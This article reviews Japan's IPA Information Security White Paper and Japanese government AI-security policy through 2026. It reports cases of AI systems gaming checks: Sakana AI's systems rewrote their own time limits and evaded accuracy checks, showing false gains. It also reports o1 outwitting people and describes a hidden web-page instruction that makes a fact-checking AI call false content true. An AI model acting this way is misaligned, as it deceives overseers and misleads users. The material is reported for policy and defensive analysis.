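# Japan's Information Security White Paper and its coverage of AI security

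## What the white paper is and how it is made

The Information Security White Paper (情報セキュリティ白書, *Jōhō Sekyuriti Hakusho*) is a yearly book on cybersecurity from IPA, a Japanese public agency. Each edition reviews the attacks, data leaks, software flaws, laws and policies of one Japanese fiscal year, which runs from April to the following March. The first edition came out in 2008. The current edition, *情報セキュリティ白書2026* (2026), covers fiscal 2025. It has a separate section on AI, and its account of attacks also covers AI because attackers now use it.

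### The agency behind it

IPA is an incorporated administrative agency (独立行政法人), a kind of Japanese public body that does government work but is legally separate from the ministries. Its predecessor was set up in October 1970 to build up a domestic software industry. The agency took its present legal form on 5 January 2004, according to Cyber Policy Portal's *Information-Technology Promotion Agency (IPA), Japan*. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) oversees it, and since April 2025 has shared that role with the Digital Agency, which is in charge of digital government.

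IPA's security centre, which opened in 1997, produces the white paper. 小山 (2025), a member of the centre, described IPA's security work in *情報セキュリティ10大脅威とその対策*, a slide presentation to a mobile-industry consortium. On the operational side, IPA takes in reports of malware and break-ins, gave first-response help in 366 cases in 2023, and answered 12,787 requests for advice in 2024. It also keeps a public database of software vulnerabilities with about 220,000 entries, certifies products, audits other public agencies, and trains and registers security specialists. The slides list the white paper under awareness-raising, along with IPA's surveys on AI security and its yearly list of Ten Major Threats.

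IPA changed its English name from Information-technology Promotion Agency, Japan to Innovation Platform Agency, Japan on 5 June 2026, according to Washinmura's *Japan's IPA Unveils New Brand Identity with 'Beyond Digital' Tagline* (2026), a summary of the agency's press release. IPA says it changed the name because its work has grown. Its main job was once to promote information technology, and it now also deals with AI, data, training, rule-making and support for strategic technologies. The Japanese name, 独立行政法人情報処理推進機構, has not changed and appears in the new logo.

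Much of that growth is recent. According to *新しい政策実装ニーズに応える公共機関の経営改革* (俣野, 2026), IPA took on the secretariat of Japan's AI Safety Institute in February 2024 and new work on national cyber defence in May 2025. In August 2025 it gained the power to invest in ventures in fields such as semiconductors and AI and to guarantee their debts, so the publisher of a yearly account of AI risk can now have a financial stake in the AI industry.

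### The yearly book

IPA used the title before the series began. In March 2006 it put an "Information Security White Paper 2006" on its website, according to a notice preserved on Hatena Bookmark (2006). That document listed ten major threats, which a panel of researchers and practitioners had picked from the events of 2005. IPA now counts it as the start of the Ten Major Threats, a separate publication, and dates the white paper from 2008 in its own history.

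IPA lists itself as both editor and publisher of the white paper, and its head, the commissioner, signs the foreword. IPA's security centre takes questions about the content. The centre's analysis group presented the white paper publicly in IPA's *白書2021に見る情報セキュリティの動向* (2021).

IPA has described the white paper's intended readers fairly consistently. In the press release *「情報セキュリティ白書 2015」を発行* (2015), IPA said it was mainly for people who develop and run systems in companies and other organisations, to teach them how attacks work and what helps against them. For ordinary computer and smartphone users, the secondary audience, the aim was only to make them aware of the threats close to home. In the foreword to IPA's *情報セキュリティ白書2025* (2025), the commissioner wrote that industry, academia and the general public all read the series, and that it exists to help them with their security measures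 and studies.

The 2026 edition is a 208-page A4 softcover. Its subtitle translates roughly as "A new era of cyber defence: prepare for double-edged evolution". The print version costs ¥2,200 including tax. The PDF is free, though INTERNET Watch's *IPA、「情報セキュリティ白書2026」PDF版の先行公開開始、サイバーセキュリティ分野の動向を網羅* (2026) reported that readers had to answer a questionnaire before downloading it. IPA had the same arrangement for the 2024 edition.

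IPA released the 2026 PDF in two versions. In the advance version, released on 30 September 2026, the web addresses in the footnotes were not linked. IPA released the version with links on 19 October, the day the printed book went on sale, along with a revision history for the PDF and errata for the print edition. The October version is the better one to cite.

The book used to come out sooner after the fiscal year it reviews. The 2015 edition went on sale on 1 July, three months after its fiscal year ended, and the 2016 edition on 15 July, according to IPA's *7月 15日より「情報セキュリティ白書 2016」の販売を開始* (2016). In 2021 the date was 30 July, and TechFeed's *IPA、「情報セキュリティ白書2024」発行* (2024) gives the same date for 2024. The foreword to the 2025 edition is dated September 2025, and in 2026 even the advance PDF came out six months after the fiscal year ended.

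AI can change a lot in six months, and IPA partly makes up for this delay by including some events from after the fiscal year ends in March. The 2025 edition nominally covers the year to March 2025 but includes a law that the Japanese parliament passed in May 2025. The 2026 edition includes Anthropic's announcement of a general-purpose AI model in April 2026 and Project YATA-Shield, the Japanese government's package of measures in response. How far past March a section goes seems to depend on its subject.

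### Four chapters

The white paper opens with an overview of the year, followed by four chapters. The chapters have been in the same order in the last two editions, but their sections have changed slightly.

| Chapter | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threats in Japan and abroad | Incident figures; cases, vulnerabilities and attacks | The same |
| 2. Notable developments | AI safety; false and misleading information | National cyber-defence measures; AI safety; false and misleading information |
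| 3. Domestic policy | Government policy; workforce; certification and cryptography; awareness work for organisations and individuals | Government policy; workforce; certification and cryptography; security in small and medium-sized firms |
| 4. International policy | Foreign and international policy; standards | The same |

IPA uses Chapter 2 for subjects it wants to single out. National cyber defence, for example, moved from the general policy chapter in 2025 to its own section in 2026, after the law of May 2025 gave the government new powers in that field. The book ends with an index and the winning entries from IPA's security-awareness contest. The 2025 edition also had six short columns between the sections, including one in which IPA used generative AI to analyse the text of the white paper itself.

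### What the statements rest on

The white paper is mostly a compilation, so the weight of any statement in it depends on where IPA got it.

Chapter 1 starts with counts. The 2025 edition covers incidents worldwide and incidents in Japan separately. For Japan, it refers to JPCERT/CC, a Japanese organisation that coordinates incident response, and NICTER, a system that monitors network traffic for signs of attack. For software vulnerabilities, it refers to IPA's own database and its American counterpart. These counts are good for following trends as long as the counting method stays the same. They are a weaker measure of total harm because counts of reports omit victims who tell nobody.

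In the rest of the chapter, IPA uses cases to cover eight subjects, from ransomware (malicious software that locks up data for a ransom) to scams aimed at individuals. Cases in the 2025 overview include a June 2024 ransomware attack that knocked out an entertainment company's video service and online shop, and an attack on a printing firm that affected about 60 of its clients. The detail in such accounts tends to come from the victims. 小山, evidently describing the same June attack, cites the company's notices and a security blog for the figures of 254,241 leaked items of personal data and about two months to restore service. When a victim company decides what to publish, it has to consider its lawyers, its customers and sometimes an extortionist. Accounts of cases involving foreign states rely on governments instead. In January 2025, Japan's police and its cabinet cybersecurity centre warned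 of a campaign, running since about 2019, to steal security and technology secrets.

Chapters 3 and 4 are based on laws, strategies, guidelines and announcements. The domestic part of the 2025 edition covers the government as a whole, the Digital Agency, METI, the communications ministry and the police in turn, and the international part does the same for the United States, Europe and China. Official documents are about the best evidence of whether a law passed or what a guideline contains, but they are much less useful for judging whether a measure works. IPA is also closely connected to its subject here, since METI oversees it and the certification section describes schemes that IPA runs, such as JC-STAR, a security label for internet-connected devices that started in March 2025.

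The white paper presents research from outside government in footnotes and charts. According to IPA's reuse rules, when IPA redraws or builds a chart from another organisation's material, it names the organisation and the document in the caption and adds that it edited or made the chart. When it reprints a chart unchanged, the caption gives only the source. IPA does not license either kind for reuse. Readers can also use the captions to tell IPA's own data from borrowed data, which helps in the 2025 section on AI, where borrowed research matters a good deal.

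### Where AI has stood in the book

In the 2021 edition, IPA's analysts highlighted digital transformation, new working habits during the pandemic, attacks through suppliers, and ransomware. In the foreword to the 2022 edition, IPA (2022) focused on telework, flaws in equipment that people had trusted, and the war in Ukraine, including the difficulty of judging whether information about the war was reliable.

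In the 2024 foreword, IPA (2024) expected cyber risk to grow as Japan put AI and connected devices into its infrastructure to make up for a shortage of workers. It also noted that governments were writing rules for AI and pointed to the Hiroshima AI Process framework, which the G7 countries had agreed in December 2023. It reported that Japan had set up its AI Safety Institute inside IPA.

AI has its own section in chapter 2 of both the 2025 and 2026 editions. In 2025 this section opens the chapter on page 76, and the next section begins on page 91. The AI section first covers the rapid development of AI, the nature of AI risk and work on AI safety. It does not reach AI security, in the narrow sense of protecting AI systems against attack, until page 85. In 2026 the AI section comes second, after the section on national cyber defence, and features Japanese government policy prominently. AI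 figures in two of the three developments that IPA highlights in its summary of the 2026 edition, once as a policy matter and once as a tool that has made ransomware and targeted attacks more sophisticated.

The book also covers AI outside those sections. In the 2025 edition, the index entry for ChatGPT lists page 10 (worldwide incidents), pages 94 and 102 (false information) and page 185 (international policy), as well as the AI section. Someone who reads only the AI section will miss much of the book's material on how criminals and propagandists use AI.

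### The government's own report

IPA's white paper is separate from the government's annual report on cybersecurity. The two are easy to confuse because *hakusho*, the Japanese word for white paper, usually means a ministry's official annual report. The 2024 issue of the government report, *Cybersecurity 2024*, combines a report on fiscal 2023 with a plan for fiscal 2024. It came from the cabinet's cybersecurity centre, then called NISC and now NCO.

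The plan has no counterpart in IPA's book. In the draft summary, 内閣サイバーセキュリティセンター's *サイバーセキュリティ２０２４（案）の概要* (2024), the government commits to preparing a bill on active cyber defence as early as possible. Active cyber defence means looking for signs of an attack before it does damage, identifying who is behind it and taking steps to stop it, which can include disabling the attacker's servers. The summary also includes measures for government offices, hospitals and other essential services. Some measures concern IPA itself, including the creation of the AI Safety Institute and a stronger capacity to analyse attacks and the geopolitics behind them.

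IPA's white paper records policy decisions after they are made. The 2025 edition lists the publication of *Cybersecurity 2024* among the policy events of July 2024 and reports that the active cyber defence bill became law in May 2025. The 2026 edition covers the preparations for putting that law into effect. IPA can describe duties created by laws or government plans and recommend precautions, but the white paper itself does not require companies to act or ministries to respond.

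## Cases and research on AI risk in the 2025 edition

AI security takes up only about three of the thirteen pages in the AI section of the 2025 edition. IPA devotes the rest to subjects such as the history of AI, bias, jobs, electricity and diplomacy. The section is in effect a general survey of AI risks because its subject is AI safety, which in Japanese official usage means reducing the social risks of AI, including unfairness and loss of privacy as well as weak security.

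### How AI developed

In IPA's account of the history of AI, developers understood less about how their systems worked as those systems performed better. In 1989 American researchers used a neural network, a program loosely modelled on the brain's nerve cells, to read handwritten postcodes. After about 2000 the internet provided far more data, and graphics chips provided the computing power to process it. Machine learning, in which software picks up patterns from data, then greatly improved spam filters and shopping recommendations. By about 2012 deep learning, which uses very large neural networks, could identify what was in a photograph. Later systems often beat people at such tasks, but nobody could explain in detail how they did it.

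ChatGPT followed in November 2022. IPA uses the EU AI Act's definition of general-purpose AI, which is AI that can competently do a wide range of tasks and fit into many kinds of system. Developing it costs so much that a few global companies lead the field. IPA attributes the fast pace of development to scaling laws, the observation that performance improves as neural networks and computing power grow. It describes this trend as having no upper limit, but an observed trend can't establish that.

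IPA discusses human-level AI only briefly. It mentions the argument that AI that equals people in every respect, or surpasses them, will arrive in the not too distant future, and adds only that the feasibility is uncertain. It makes no forecast and weighs no evidence for or against the argument, although it reports in the same paragraph that general-purpose AI was overtaking human scores on one benchmark after another. The remark reflects the agency's caution in mid-2025 and is of little help in judging how likely human-level AI is.

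IPA focuses more on the practical choice of whether an organisation should use general-purpose AI for its benefits and accept the risk, keep to older AI that does less but that people understand better, or adopt general-purpose AI with thorough precautions. It leaves the decision to the reader.

### Three classes of risk

IPA takes its risk categories from the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a survey by independent academics that the British government published in January 2025. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. Malfunction is when AI behaves in a way its user did not intend, though no one meant harm. Systemic risk arises when AI works properly but its spread upsets some balance in society, for instance by putting people out of work.

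The scheme sorts risks by cause, not by severity, so a biased CV filter and a machine that nobody can switch off both count as malfunctions.

### Misuse

The most striking Japanese case, reported in the press in February 2025, involved three junior-high and high-school students who used general-purpose AI to hack a mobile carrier. They reportedly logged in to its contract system repeatedly and made money from it. IPA cites the case to support a wider worry that AI lets people without advanced skills carry out cyberattacks. One news case can show that this is possible but not how common it is, and IPA does not say how much of the work the AI did. Lax identity checks were apparently another cause. According to the newspaper headline in IPA's footnote, the boy who allegedly led the group said they were the reason he picked the carrier.

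IPA cites an experiment in which AI proposed 40,000 possible new chemical weapons in six hours. It also cites a demonstration in which someone asked a general-purpose AI for advice on biological weapons, had commercial services make DNA based on its answers, and carried the result into the White House. The experiment produced only a list of candidate chemicals, and the demonstration did not involve making a weapon either. IPA points out that states control the materials, so AI would mainly fill gaps in knowledge, and it calls the debate unsettled.

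Its other examples of misuse concern deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. They include a 2022 video in which Ukraine's president appeared to surrender. Such cases prove that people try to deceive the public with AI, but they do not show whether the public believes the fakes.

### Malfunction and loss of control

IPA's first example of malfunction is an inflated test result. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% of candidates on a simulated American bar exam. A later re-evaluation found that its score would have been average at best among people who passed. IPA concludes that a narrow set of tests cannot establish whether AI is reliable, and that people should check its work. In 2023, for example, a New York lawyer used AI to prepare court papers that cited six non-existent precedents.

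Japan's Children and Families Agency had been developing AI to help child-guidance centres decide whether to take a child into temporary protection when they suspected abuse. The white paper cites a March 2025 report by the public broadcaster NHK that the agency had shelved the tool because the accuracy of its judgments was in doubt in about 60% of cases. The 60% is not an error rate for AI in social work, because IPA does not give the number of cases or the standard for doubting a judgment. IPA also does not say whether the tool tended to leave children in danger or to remove them needlessly. The case is better evidence for testing before use, since the agency found the problem in time.

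The white paper illustrates bias with an older case. Around 2014, Amazon tested an AI system that graded job applications, and the system marked down women who applied for technical posts. Amazon had trained it on past hiring decisions, which favoured men, and abandoned the project. This case is more informative than most because it shows how the bias arose, since a system that learns from skewed decisions will repeat them. IPA notes that such bias is hard to fix when society itself is skewed, because cleaner data may not exist.

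IPA illustrates loss of control with a factory where AI runs the machines. People have lost control if they can no longer intervene, even with an emergency stop, and serious damage can follow if the AI is also doing something they did not want.

In August 2024, Sakana AI announced the AI Scientist, a system meant to automate research from the first idea to the finished paper. While working, the system rewrote the time limit on its own experiments. In February 2025, the company presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses AI to make AI software run faster, and claimed large gains. But the system had found a flaw in the code that evaluated its work and was avoiding the accuracy checks. Sakana AI acknowledged this and said it would fix the problem.

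In both experiments, the system got around a limit or a test that people had set, and the second system led its developer to believe in gains that were not real. Such behaviour could lead to a loss of control, but neither case meets IPA's description of one, since people found the fault and could still correct it. IPA adds that OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research saw a similar tendency to outwit people in o1, an advanced reasoning model. This makes it harder to dismiss the behaviour as peculiar to one company's software.

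### Systemic risk

Most of the statistics are about systemic risk. The best known concerns Upwork, an American freelancing website. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and February 2024, job postings fell by 16 to 33% in fields such as writing, customer service and translation. Pay for translation fell by more than 20%.

IPA acknowledges that these figures do not show a rise in unemployment. They also come from one website, and timing alone is not enough to separate the effect of ChatGPT from other changes in demand. Because IPA selected fields in which AI is useful, the range does not represent freelance work as a whole. Still, a fall in both postings and pay is what one would expect if clients were giving some of this work to AI.

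IPA's other figures vary in kind, and some are only loosely about AI:

| Subject | Figure | Kind of evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional writing | 40% less time, with better quality | Experiment | AI speeds up this task; the effect on hiring is a further step |
| American wages | Automation accounts for over half of the growth in wage inequality from 1980 to 2016 | Statistical study | The effect of earlier technology, before ChatGPT |
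| Cost of training leading AI | Two- to threefold growth a year; possibly over $1 billion by 2027 | Estimate and projection | Why few companies can compete |
| Google in 2023 | Data-centre electricity up 17%; emissions from purchased energy up 37% | Company report | Growth in total use, of which AI is an unknown share |

On copyright, IPA relies on lawsuits, including those Getty Images and the *New York Times* filed in 2023. Only the outcomes of such cases can show whether anyone broke the law. On privacy, IPA concedes that the degree of risk is unclear.

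### Work on AI safety

IPA distinguishes two senses of AI safety. The narrow sense is a set of properties an AI system should have, such as fair output, decisions that people can examine afterwards and protection against attack. The broad sense covers everything a society does to keep the risk acceptable, including regulation. Engineers deal mainly with the narrow sense, while managers and governments deal mainly with the broad sense, which is also IPA's focus.

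The 2025 edition mainly recommends AI governance, which amounts to ordinary risk management. An organisation lists what could go wrong, works out how each event could happen and how bad it would be, decides whether it can accept the risk, takes precautions where it cannot, and then repeats the process. Assessment is the weak point, as IPA reports that no standard method exists for AI. Organisations therefore probably adapt methods from elsewhere.

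Testing also has gaps. The usual method is the benchmark, a large set of questions that a computer can mark. The questions might check, for example, whether a model refuses to write malicious software. Benchmarks mostly test the model alone, so they miss flaws in the system around it, such as a vulnerable database. Most also test one question at a time and miss problems that develop over a long conversation. In red teaming, specialists attack the whole system as a real attacker would, and can find such problems. IPA refers readers to J-AISI's guides for the details, and warns that unknown risks remain even after a clean result.

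The part on diplomacy describes a change in governments' attitudes. At a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU called for cooperation on AI risk, and Britain announced the first AI Safety Institute. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Britain and the United States declined to sign the joint declaration. The same month, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work. IPA was unsure whether other countries would follow. It saw some agreement on what the risks are, but not on how large or likely they are.

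### AI security

IPA says AI security has no settled definition, so it uses the term in two senses. The narrow sense is protecting AI systems from attack. The broad sense also includes protecting society from people who use AI for online attacks. IPA needs the broad sense because even perfect security for a company's own AI doesn't stop a criminal from building another.

IPA knew of no large attack on AI systems that had caused serious social harm by the end of March 2025. It does list security flaws in PyTorch, a widely used AI software library, in the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and in the database behind the Chinese AI service DeepSeek. Although these flaws show only that attacks were possible, they support the view that AI systems were less well defended against ordinary hacking than against attacks designed specifically for AI.

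The evidence on deception is mixed. IPA describes an explosion in phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) after ChatGPT appeared. One of its sources, a press release from the security vendor SlashNext, put the increase at 1,265%. The timing makes a link plausible but does not prove one. AI's role is clearer in a separate fraud, in which criminals used deepfakes to pose as a company's chief financial officer and stole about ¥4 billion, though this is a single case.

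IPA is more sceptical about the risk AI poses to elections, reporting that fake content had mostly failed to spread on social media, partly because it was clumsy. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the 2024 presidential election over undeclared funding and suspected foreign influence, but IPA says nobody knows how much AI contributed.

For the outlook, IPA summarises a two-year forecast that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made in January 2024. The forecast period ended about four months after IPA published the white paper. The centre thought it almost certain that AI would make attacks more frequent and more harmful over those two years, mainly by improving existing methods.

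The advice on protecting AI systems is mostly to apply ordinary security measures more thoroughly and to take extra care in training models. IPA found no standard measures against the misuse of AI, though it considered AI a promising tool for defenders. It also asked whether the people in charge of AI or those in charge of security should be responsible for protecting a company's AI systems, and reported that discussion of this had barely begun.

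### Borrowed evidence

IPA did not measure any of this itself. The section's 150 footnotes cite journal papers, government reports, company announcements and many news articles. The section is a good starting point because it gives Japanese readers a wide range of foreign research in thirteen pages and lets them trace each claim to its source. IPA also uses one source to correct another, as with the bar exam. However, striking cases are more likely to be included than uneventful ones, and IPA does not explain how it made its selection.

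The white paper's figures are worth checking against the sources in its footnotes, because one passage makes the misuse of AI look far larger than its source does. On page 86, IPA writes that more than 300 groups were involved in misusing ChatGPT for cyberattacks, including 160 with state backing and 50 ransomware gangs. The source, Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), gives those numbers for all the groups that Microsoft tracks, whether or not they used AI. It profiles only five groups, as a sample, with links to Russia, North Korea, Iran and China. They used AI for tasks such as research, translation, simple programming and drafting phishing messages. Microsoft added that its work with OpenAI had not found significant attacks using the models they monitored closely.

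In its errata of 30 September 2025 for the printed book, IPA changed the date of the Amazon project from about 2018 to about 2014. It also clarified that Google's 17% referred to electricity, not all energy, and that the 37% covered emissions from purchased energy, not the whole company's emissions. IPA did not correct the misreading of Microsoft's figures.

### How one finding aged

The delay in publication matters most for statements about what AI cannot do. On page 78, IPA writes that, fortunately, experts judged general-purpose AI incapable of fully automating advanced cyberattacks as of summer 2024. The judgment comes from a 2024 talk by Michael Kouremetis and colleagues at Black Hat, a security conference. On page 86, IPA repeats it as the position "at present", without the date, but warns that technical progress could change the situation suddenly. The book came out in September 2025,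 about a year after the judgment was made.

By then, the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (April 2025) had described a later set of tests by Kouremetis and colleagues, whose preliminary results pointed to a significant advance in AI-enabled cyber threats. Such an advance falls short of full automation, so it did not refute the earlier judgment, but it was a reason to state clearly when that judgment was made.

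The change was much larger by the following spring. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, and AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, it succeeded in six of ten attempts in later tests and also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

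In these controlled tests, AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to a network with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The results therefore apply to small, weakly protected networks, and AISI could not say whether the model would get into a well-defended one. Real attackers also lagged behind the laboratory results, at least just before the model appeared. Microsoft reported in *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2 April 2026) that attacks using AI typically still had a person in the loop.

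Even so, the 2025 edition was badly outdated by spring 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a rough measure of the change. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it grew about fourfold between late 2024 and the book's publication, and nearly sixfold again in the year before the next edition replaced it. Mythos Preview then exceeded the trend. IPA's *AI利用者のためのセキュリティ豆知識* (2026), a guide for AI users, now opens with a warning that its contents may be out of date within a few months.

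## Government policy on AI security in the 2026 edition

IPA's summary of the 2026 edition focuses on two government decisions in its account of the AI section (2.2): the Cybersecurity Strategy of December 2025 and Project YATA-Shield, the government's response to Anthropic's April 2026 model. The categories come from the Strategy, while most of the government's actions are part of YATA-Shield.

### The three headings of the Cybersecurity Strategy

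The cabinet adopted the five-year Strategy on 23 December 2025. It covers much more than AI. According to Adnkronos' *Japan Govt Adopts New Cybersecurity Strategy* (2025), the cabinet called state-sponsored attacks by China, Russia and North Korea "serious threats" and planned a system in which the police, the Defence Ministry and the Self-Defence Forces would work together to neutralise critical attacks. It also treated attacks that use AI as a new and increasingly severe risk. The government grouped its work on AI under three headings.

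Protecting AI systems (AIに係る安全性確保) means defending the AI itself. *AI セキュリティ分科会取りまとめ* (2025), a report on securing AI by an expert panel at the communications ministry, gives an example. An attacker hides a sentence in a web page that tells any fact-checking AI to declare the page true. When a user asks a chatbot to check the page, the chatbot follows the hidden instruction and reports that false information is true. Specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker puts the instruction in material the AI will read instead of typing it into the chatbot.

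Countering attacks that use AI (AIを悪用したサイバー攻撃への対処) would cover, for example, an intruder who uses an AI model to find a flaw in a power company's software and exploits it before the company has installed a fix.

Using AI for defence (AIを活用したサイバーセキュリティ確保) means defenders use the same tool as attackers. A software company, for example, might run a capable model over its own code and fix the flaws before release. Finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the aim is to exploit it or fix it, so much depends on whether attackers or defenders get the best model first.

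The Japanese heading on protecting AI systems is misleading. It uses *anzensei* (安全性), the ordinary word for safety, but the official English gloss is "Security for AI". A reader who translates the heading literally will take it to mean AI safety in the broad official sense and expect far more than it covers. The title of section 2.2 uses the same word, and which sense IPA means is unclear from the title alone.

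IPA's *AIセキュリティ短信 2026年 6月号* (2026), a bulletin on AI security, sorted the news under the Strategy's three headings. The next issue, *AI セキュリティ短信 2026 年 8 月号* (2026), added "AI safety" as a fourth. The Japan Network Security Association (JNSA), an industry group, also separated safety from "Security for AI" in *CISOがおさえておきたいAIセキュリティの基本* (2026), a guide for heads of corporate security.

AI safety and AI security overlap in practice. The ministry's panel pointed out that training a model to refuse harmful requests for safety reasons also makes it harder to attack. But a determined attacker writes more sophisticated inputs than an ordinary user, so a model that is safe enough for everyday use may still need further protection.

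### How Project YATA-Shield came about

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which later completed a simulated network attack in British tests. 坂本 (2026) recounts in *今話題の Claude Mythos 騒動をまとめる* that Anthropic considered the model so good at finding vulnerabilities that criminals might misuse it. The company therefore limited access to large technology firms, operators of critical infrastructure and similar organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI likewise limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to certain verified users. The best tools for finding flaws in Japanese systems thus belonged to American companies, which decided who could use them.

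Japan's financial regulator, the Financial Services Agency, acted first. On 24 April it met with the governor of the Bank of Japan, the heads of the three largest banks, the Tokyo Stock Exchange and the cabinet's National Cybersecurity Office (NCO). Katayama, the finance minister, called the threat a clear and present danger. She argued that financial systems are unusually exposed because they are highly interconnected and process transactions in real time, so one attack could quickly disturb markets or shake confidence in banks.

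The wider package, Project YATA-Shield, followed on 18 May. Ministries adopted it at their first joint meeting on cyber risks from AI, as Sakamaki (2026) reported in *Japan issues cybersecurity measures in response to Mythos, frontier AI threats*. "YATA" stands for "Yielding Advanced Threat Awareness with AI" and alludes to the Yata no Kagami, a sacred mirror that is one of Japan's three imperial regalia. The NCO explained that a mirror reflects things accurately, and that the government wanted to see the threat accurately in order to defend against it. This explanation appears in the NCO's outline of the package, which the health ministry (厚生労働省) reproduced in *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*.

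### What the package contains

Five of the nine measures are about finding and fixing vulnerabilities. The government undertook to:

- work more closely with foreign governments and large technology companies
- warn software vendors
- provide technical support through J-AISI and others
- promote the development of relevant technology
- use highly capable AI to strengthen Japan's own cyber defences

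The other four would have the government warn critical infrastructure operators, extend the financial sector's early work to other sectors, support training, and take precautions in its own systems. The package covered operators in 15 sectors, including telecommunications, finance and medicine, according to the Jiji Press report *Japan to Strengthen Cyber Defense for Critical Infrastructure*.

J-AISI's task is the least defined. The NCO's outline gives it a single line, on technical support. J-AISI's *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), from a week before Anthropic's announcement, is organized around methods of evaluating AI, rules and standards, international cooperation and outreach to industry. Helping to deal with large numbers of newly discovered software flaws would be rather different work.

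In a joint notice, nine government bodies asked senior managers at infrastructure operators to take charge and to assume that attackers would misuse the new models. They told operators to expect people to find and fix more vulnerabilities, and to do so faster. Much of the practical advice was old: keep track of equipment, install fixes promptly, and prepare to respond to and recover from incidents. The government drew on British advice about basic precautions and American advice about isolating and restoring systems.

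It asked software vendors to use capable AI to remove flaws before release and to produce fixes sooner afterwards. It also promised to check government bodies' compliance, including through audits by the NCO. Ministries were to check on infrastructure operators too, but the notice to those operators is a request and is not legally binding.

### What the government had done by late 2026

Ministries began to spread the message at once. On 28 May the transport ministry (国土交通省) held a public-private dialogue on the subject, scheduled for half an hour including speeches. In its slides, the ministry warned operators not to assume that a network is safe because it has no connection to the internet. It also suggested that they store backups separately and practise restoring them.

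In July the cabinet revised its seven-month-old AI policy guidelines. According to *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity*, the revision called for continually strengthening measures against cyberattacks.

The government took a more substantial step on 31 July, when its cybersecurity headquarters, chaired by the prime minister, made YATA-Shield one of two priorities for fiscal 2026. The headquarters also promised to drastically strengthen J-AISI and adopted a common standard for critical infrastructure in 16 sectors, including postal services. The lawyers 清水 and 石川 (2026) describe these decisions in *サイバーセキュリティ戦略本部、「重要インフラのサイバーセキュリティ対策のための統一基準」等を決定*.

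Before the standard, levels of protection varied between sectors, and the government had never identified the individual operators it expected to act. Under the standard, ministries are to name these operators and write common requirements into each sector's safety standards. One requirement is to take account of faster and larger attacks that use AI. The lawyers expected the standard to take effect in October 2026, after a public consultation.

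The government may also have obtained access to Mythos itself, though the evidence for this important claim is weak. PulseAugur's *Japan secures access to AI model Mythos for cyber defense*, an aggregator's summary of a Japanese news report, describes a plan to use the model in work with software vendors.

In October, Martins (2026) reported in *A spate of cyber attacks has rocked Japan* that more than 100 cyberattacks had hit major sectors that year. The ruling party wanted an emergency taskforce to strengthen AI defences, and on 6 November the government announced an emergency package worth ¥10 billion ($63 million). By comparison, a British non-profit estimated that a single attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused losses of over ¥390 billion, according to METI policy slides from April 2026.

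Under the November package, METI was to form a "top gun" team by the end of the month, according to ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026). The team would use AI to counter hackers and look for weaknesses in networks, and would work with technology companies and AI developers in friendly countries. A separate "cyber rescue team" would give emergency help to companies under attack. The government also planned to strengthen its capacity for active cyber defence. ABC News says this practice was legalised in October 2026, but parliament passed the law in May 2025, so October is probably when the powers took effect.

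On November 27, the NCO launched an "Outreach Team" of several dozen officials, Jiji Press reported in *Japan Govt Launches Unit to Advise Firms on Cyber Threats* (2026). The team uses intelligence from companies and friendly governments to contact firms that attackers have already hit or seem likely to hit next, and urges them to check their systems. IPA published the 2026 edition before the November measures, so they could appear only in a later edition.

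### Which instruments are law

Most of Japan's policy on AI security is voluntary for companies.

| Instrument | Status | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Promotion Act (May 2025) | Law, with no penalties for companies | Mainly the government; companies have a duty to cooperate |
| Cybersecurity Strategy (December 2025) | Cabinet decision | Government bodies |
| AI Guidelines for Business | Voluntary guidance | Everyone who develops, provides or uses AI in business |
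| Communications ministry's AI security guideline (March 2026) | Voluntary guidance | AI developers and providers |
| Project YATA-Shield (May 2026) | Government programme, with requests to companies | Government bodies, infrastructure operators, software vendors |
| Common infrastructure standard (July 2026) | Government standard | Ministries directly, and operators through each sector's safety standards |

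The AI Promotion Act is meant to encourage AI research and use, and it is much less strict than the EU's AI Act. It requires the government to draw up a basic plan for AI, apparently the document the cabinet revised in July. A company that leaves its chatbot open to attack does not violate the Act, although other laws, such as the one on personal data, may apply.

The AI Guidelines for Business, from METI and the communications ministry, contain ten principles for developers, providers and users of AI (林, 2026), including security. Because the guidelines cover security only in outline, the communications ministry wrote a separate guideline on technical precautions, *AI のセキュリティ確保のための技術的対策に係るガイドライン* (総務省, 2026). It was published in March 2026, by the end of the fiscal year, as the government had promised in June 2025.

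The ministry's panel had prepared the draft, which dealt mainly with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and with two attacks that need only text input. One is prompt injection, in which an attacker tricks the model into producing something it should not. The other is denial of service, in which the attacker gives the model so much work that it slows down, stops or runs up a large bill.

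The panel recommended several layers of defence, none of which it thought sufficient alone. Developers can train a model to give the operator's rules priority over instructions from users or web pages. Providers can add filters that inspect the model's input, the outside material it reads and its output. They can also give the model as few permissions as possible, which limits the damage when the other defences fail.

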